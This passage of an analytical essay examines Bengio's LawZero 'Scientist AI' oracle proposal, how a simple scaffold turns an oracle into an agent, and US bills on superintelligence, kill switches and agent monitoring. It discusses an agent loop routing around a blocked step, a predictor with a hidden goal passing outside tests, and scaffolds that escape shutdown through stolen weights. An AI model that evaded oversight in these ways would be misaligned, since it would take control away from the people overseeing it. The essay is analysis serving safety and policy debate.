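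The model probably exaggerates how completely this would happen, because it assumes that a genius's answers are always exact. Agrawal and Gans warn, in related work summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), that an AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production", for example because of poor data or the way people behave. Organisations would have to run pilots and audits to find out which solutions work. This would create jobs for people who can test answers, including some who used to produce them.

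Agrawal and Gans also expect that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand. When thinking becomes cheap, whatever people still need alongside it tends to rise in price. In medical research, this would include laboratory space, clinics that can run trials, patients willing to join them, and specialists who can tell a sound proposal from a merely plausible one. The people who own or provide these resources could gain a good deal from an oracle, possibly more than the company selling its answers, if competition from similar oracles kept the price of those answers low.

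## Would a knowledge-only AI stay that way?

A programmer can turn an oracle into an agent without changing the oracle at all. A short scaffold asks which available action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports what happened, and asks again. If *h* is the record of events so far and *G* is the goal, each round selects

$$a^{*}=\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; Q\big(G \mid h, \operatorname{do}(a)\big),$$

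which is the action *a* that makes the goal most probable according to the Predictor, *Q*. Every probability can be honest, and the Predictor needs no preference about the goal. The preference comes entirely from the instruction to pick the highest number.

The malaria ministry might build such a system to keep its clinics stocked. The scaffold would query the oracle for the order or email most likely to prevent a shortage, send it, and then query the oracle for the next step. A good design therefore can't by itself keep an oracle from becoming part of an agent. The oracle's owners, their customers and the law also affect whether that happens.

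### Asking for a plan and running a loop

People on AI safety forums disagree about whether asking an oracle for a plan and then following it is any safer than letting an AI act on its own. In one exchange, some commenters thought an oracle could behave like an agent if people carried out its plans, and the strong version of this view is that an oracle is harmless only if everyone ignores it.

Another commenter replied that what matters is how the system arrives at its output. An agent selects outputs that will bring about some outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs depend on how people will respond, whereas an oracle's answer depends only on what is true. If the ministry asks whether a compound is toxic, it should get the same answer whether it plans to obey the oracle, ignore it or do the opposite (leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts). This commenter agreed that a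 loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but found a written plan much less worrying. The response was that a plan was plausibly, but not certainly, less worrying.

The distinction is convincing for questions of fact but less so for plans. The plan most likely to succeed is one that allows for how opponents will react, so asking for it involves the same kind of selection as the loop, but only once.

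Making the selection only once still limits what a plan can do. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, all ten will work only 11 per cent of the time. If a loop can detect each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 66 per cent. This is why people will want loops, but it also makes loops harder to stop. If an official blocks a step, a loop can treat that as another failure and try to get round it, whereas a written plan can't respond.

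The protection disappears if the plan is a program. One participant in the exchange pointed out that many people would ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then install it. The oracle would have answered one question, but the robot could run that code in a loop for years. A ministry that wants its oracle only to supply knowledge should therefore be much more careful with executable code than with answers meant for people to read.

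### Bengio's extension to agents

Bengio no longer presents Scientist AI mainly as an oracle, and his organisation, the one most closely associated with knowledge-only AI, does not plan for its AI to stay that way. In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 16 April 2026, he said he had concentrated on predictors without goals that people could use as "safe oracles", and that he could have communicated this better. He said the world was demanding agents, so his next step after the guardrail would be to build an agent from the honest predictor. This was partly a change of emphasis, since Goldman (2026) had reported in January, in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he envisaged more capable systems built on an honest foundation.

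The agent would work much like the ministry's loop, except that the question would include safety. Bengio gives the example of asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects to prove the same kind of guarantee for this agent as for the Predictor by reusing the mathematics and modifying the training.

A theorem supports the Predictor, though nobody has measured the quantities that would make its bound reassuring. So far, only Bengio's expectation supports the agent, and the July safety case left agents to future work. At least four things could go wrong in moving from the Predictor to the agent.

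The first is the training rule, consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding the Predictor for what its answers are expected to cause. An agent has to choose actions for what they are expected to cause, so a proof for the agent must replace this condition with another. Bengio might rely on people writing down the goal and an honest predictor judging the results, but that different argument needs its own proof.

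A scaffold that searches for the best action also tends to pick actions the Predictor has overrated. Suppose 1,000 possible actions each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates vary around this with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 66 per cent, and the scaffold will choose that action because of the error. The same happens when an oracle ranks compounds, but there a mistake results in a failed test. Similarly, a scaffold that searches for low-risk actions will tend to find those whose risk the Predictor has underestimated.

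Small risks also add up. If every action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of causing such harm at least once. Risk accumulates in the same way for an oracle's guardrail, but an agent can take 1,000 actions in an afternoon.

Finally, the wording of the question matters. Suppose one spraying programme has a 90 per cent chance of clearing a district of malaria and a 95 per cent chance of poisoning nobody, while another has chances of 60 and 99.9 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of achieving both goals is 86 per cent for the first programme and 60 per cent for the second. An agent that maximised this chance would choose the first and accept a one in 20 risk of poisoning people. The scaffold would have to rule out programmes whose risk of harm exceeded some limit before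 it compared the rest. Bengio gave the question only as an illustration, so this problem adds a requirement for the final design but does not refute it.

Bengio also wants the same model to serve as both agent and guardrail, answering different kinds of questions. According to Wiblin, an agent trained together with its guardrail would not learn to trick it, as a separately trained adversary might. But the agent and guardrail would then have all the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model doesn't predict that a spray is poisonous, it will both recommend and approve it. A second predictor, trained on different data, would be a useful check.

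### Honest answers for dishonest purposes

LawZero's guarantee does not cover what people do with an oracle's honest answers, which are as accurate for a poisoner as for a chemist.

Bengio now worries more about a small group seizing power than about an accidental loss of control, mostly because he sees a technical way to prevent accidents and so fears them less than he did. His ranking therefore depends on Scientist AI working and on developers adopting it. Someone who doubts either could share his fears about dictatorship and still rank loss of control first.

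Bengio fears that such a group could use AI to watch the population, shape public opinion, find opponents and develop weapons. He thinks the resulting dictatorship would be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century, which lacked this technology.

An oracle could help a dictator considerably by predicting which officers are likely to refuse an order, or which of 1,000 speeches is most likely to make voters accept a cancelled election. But the dictator would still need police, soldiers and clerks, and some of them might refuse orders or reveal the plans. AI agents could replace many of the clerks, and robots could perhaps replace some of the soldiers. Limiting AI to answering questions would therefore preserve one of the older checks on tyranny, though the oracle would still weaken others.

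There are three main ways to limit misuse, and they fail in different places.

| Option | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Outsiders with harmful aims | The people who control access |
| Withheld answers | Users whose harmful purpose the guardrail recognises | Anyone who can remove the guardrail, or who splits a harmful project into innocent questions |
| Shared ownership | One owner acting alone | Owners who agree with each other, and thieves |

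Restricting access could make the concentration of power worse. If only one government may consult the best oracle, the restriction shuts out terrorists, but also the opposition, the courts and the press. Withholding only dangerous answers is less drastic, because the public can still ask about subjects such as malaria, but neither option restrains the oracle's owner.

Bengio therefore favours shared ownership, with a coalition of countries, initially democracies. In the simplest treaty he describes, they would agree to develop advanced AI safely, never to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. He thinks a diverse coalition could withstand a "bad apple" better than any single company or government. LawZero has made a small start with a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and is chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the NIKE Foundation. Bengio told Goldman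 that the board would help decide whom to work with and how to keep the method from becoming "a tool of domination".

Much would depend on whether the members each held a copy of the software or shared control of a single one. If ten governments each kept a copy, and each copy had a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 18 per cent. If they kept a single copy, and six of the ten had to agree before anyone could alter its guardrail, the risk of theft would stay at 2 per cent and no government could remove the guardrail alone. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, from American companies.

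The best arrangement probably combines wide access to a guarded oracle with shared control of the guardrail. It would be slow to negotiate, and the members would need ways to check for cheating. Bengio asks governments to fund research on such checks. Inspectors might detect a large training run from the chips and electricity it needs, but a scaffold is a small piece of ordinary code, and it is hard to see how they would find one on a government's own computers.

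### Whether LawZero can compete

These choices matter only if someone builds a good oracle. By the time of Wiblin's interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support. It would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones.

Bengio replies that most of the work already exists. Scientist AI could use the same kinds of network, the same training algorithm and much of the same data as today's models, and would differ mainly in the format of the data and in what training rewards. LawZero can also test the idea cheaply in two ways. It can train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It can also adapt an existing open model, which loses the mathematical guarantee but would quickly show whether honesty can improve without a collapse in ability.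 The first test is more important because it would use the method LawZero wants others to adopt.

Bengio thinks a model trained to find causes might even be more capable. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies hadn't understood the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them busy with small changes to their current method. He has since published the mathematics, so the first explanation is now weaker. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the present race might gamble on a different approach, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither named such a company.

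Demand for agents is a harder problem than money. Bengio said at Davos in 2025 that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", Goldman reports. A commenter on the interview identified two disadvantages of avoiding agents. An oracle might have less knowledge than an agent, because it can't gather its own data, and it might also achieve less with the knowledge it has. An army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim would be at a disadvantage against one whose equally intelligent AI aims and fires. A business with an excellent AI adviser would face a similar disadvantage against one staffed entirely by AI.

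This adds to Gwern's argument about the disadvantage of waiting for people, and it is strongest where rivals compete directly and speed decides who wins. It applies less to the malaria ministry, which has no rival trying to reach the same patients first. RAND's simulations suggest that a whole economy could manage without agents for a time, but an army or a company that gave them up alone might not survive long enough to benefit.

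LawZero's guardrail avoids much of this competition because companies could add it to agents they already sell. Be Giant gives Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. If the guardrail worked, companies would have paid for a good predictor, which scientists could then use as an oracle. But it would also make agents safer to use and so more popular, which could leave the world with fewer knowledge-only systems even if the guardrail succeeded for LawZero.

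Another commenter on the interview expected trouble even if a slightly superhuman Scientist AI arrived in time. A few careful people would ask it whether their plan for building superintelligence was likely to end in disaster, and stop if it was. Many others would only ask how to build superintelligence. A third group would go ahead despite a bad forecast, to get there before the reckless ones. A more hopeful commenter thought an honest forecast of disaster could make people cooperate, if somebody also restrained the dangerous projects.

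### What the proposed ban would cover

The broadest attempt to restrain them is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is still in committee.

Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would cover an oracle that knew more than people about most subjects, even if it had no goals and could only print probabilities. Its definition is based on ability and includes any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors' speeches, however, are about machines that act for themselves. Sanders asked whether people really want a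 superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A weaker oracle could also be illegal. The bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, points out that one trait is enough for a system to be banned, and that the ban covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying such a system, including inside a company. The table applies five of these traits, taken from Reason and from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), to a very capable oracle. The second column is a judgement.

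| Precursor trait | Would a very capable oracle have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Almost certainly, since it could advise AI researchers as well as chemists |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, unless the law ignored answers that a guardrail withholds |
| Hacking into computers | In part: it might find a weakness but could not exploit it |
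| Deceiving humans | Unclear: training would not reward deception, but the oracle could predict which lies people would believe |
| Modifying its own functions | No, unless a scaffold allowed it |

The first row is the most damaging for LawZero. Sanders and Casar's press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, describes this trait as the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". An oracle wouldn't do that, because people would still run the research. But the bill's wording includes accelerating research, which an oracle would have to do for the economic claim to hold. It is hard to imagine an oracle that transformed chemistry but was of little use in computer science.

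Bengio asks more narrowly that companies not use *untrusted* AI to design the next generation, so a predictor that had earned trust might be allowed to help. The bill would ban systems based on their abilities, even if they were trustworthy.

There is a good argument for ignoring autonomy, however. If a short scaffold can turn an oracle into an agent, a law that exempted oracles would have a large loophole. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, which shows they had considered this kind of evasion. But closing the loophole would also ban the safest version of a very capable AI.

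The bill would not affect most narrow oracles. A hurricane forecaster, for example, has none of the traits in the table. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The temporary pause on advanced AI applies to systems whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Landes. LawZero's small experimental models would probably fall below this limit, while a full-scale Predictor would probably exceed it.

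### What Amodei's rules would require

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for a less drastic law. Under these principles, described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of selling them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

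These principles depend mainly on capability, so all five would apply to a very capable oracle. The last still leaves room for LawZero's argument, because if safeguards count, an honest predictor could win approval where an equally capable agent failed. LawZero would then have to show that its training method works as a safeguard, which is a much better position than having to show that its system isn't intelligent.

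The evaluators inside the company could check directly whether developers followed consequence invariance if they could read the training code and see how the developers chose between versions. Outside testing may not reveal this, because a predictor with a hidden goal might answer every test question honestly. But thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that companies could game the risk assessments.

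The waiting period suits an oracle less well. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei wants the wait to keep humans involved in AI development. With a true oracle, humans are already involved, because nothing happens until somebody reads the answer. Lawmakers could allow a shorter wait for systems that only answer questions. But a laboratory that pasted the answers straight into its training code would effectively have an automated development loop, so lawmakers would also need a rule about how laboratories use the answers.

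### Rules that single out autonomy

A few proposals treat autonomy separately from capability. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2938* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so even a brilliant oracle would not qualify. The oracle's developer might still have to put it through the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying. This division is sensible because all powerful systems would be tested, while the superintelligence category would be reserved for those that act.

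The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September 2026, comes closest to regulating the step from oracle to agent. It would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that organisations would get guidelines on how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether their uses are acceptable. The ministry's oracle would presumably need no such supervision until somebody connected it to the ordering system. The guidelines would help a ministry that wanted to know what its software was doing, but would do little about a user who deliberately hid a scaffold.

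The AI Kill Switch Act, also described by WLRN, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to suspend it or shut it down, which could include cutting off users. A company that ran an oracle on its own computers could use this ability to stop a dangerous scaffold, because the scaffold needs an answer from the oracle at every step. It could not stop a scaffold that used a downloaded or stolen copy of the model.

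None of this is law yet. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate. But President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could veto it. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat agreed. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract that much support, and is more confident about measures against the theft of model weights. Both would help a company keep control of an oracle it already wanted to restrict, but the company could still turn the oracle into an agent and sell it.
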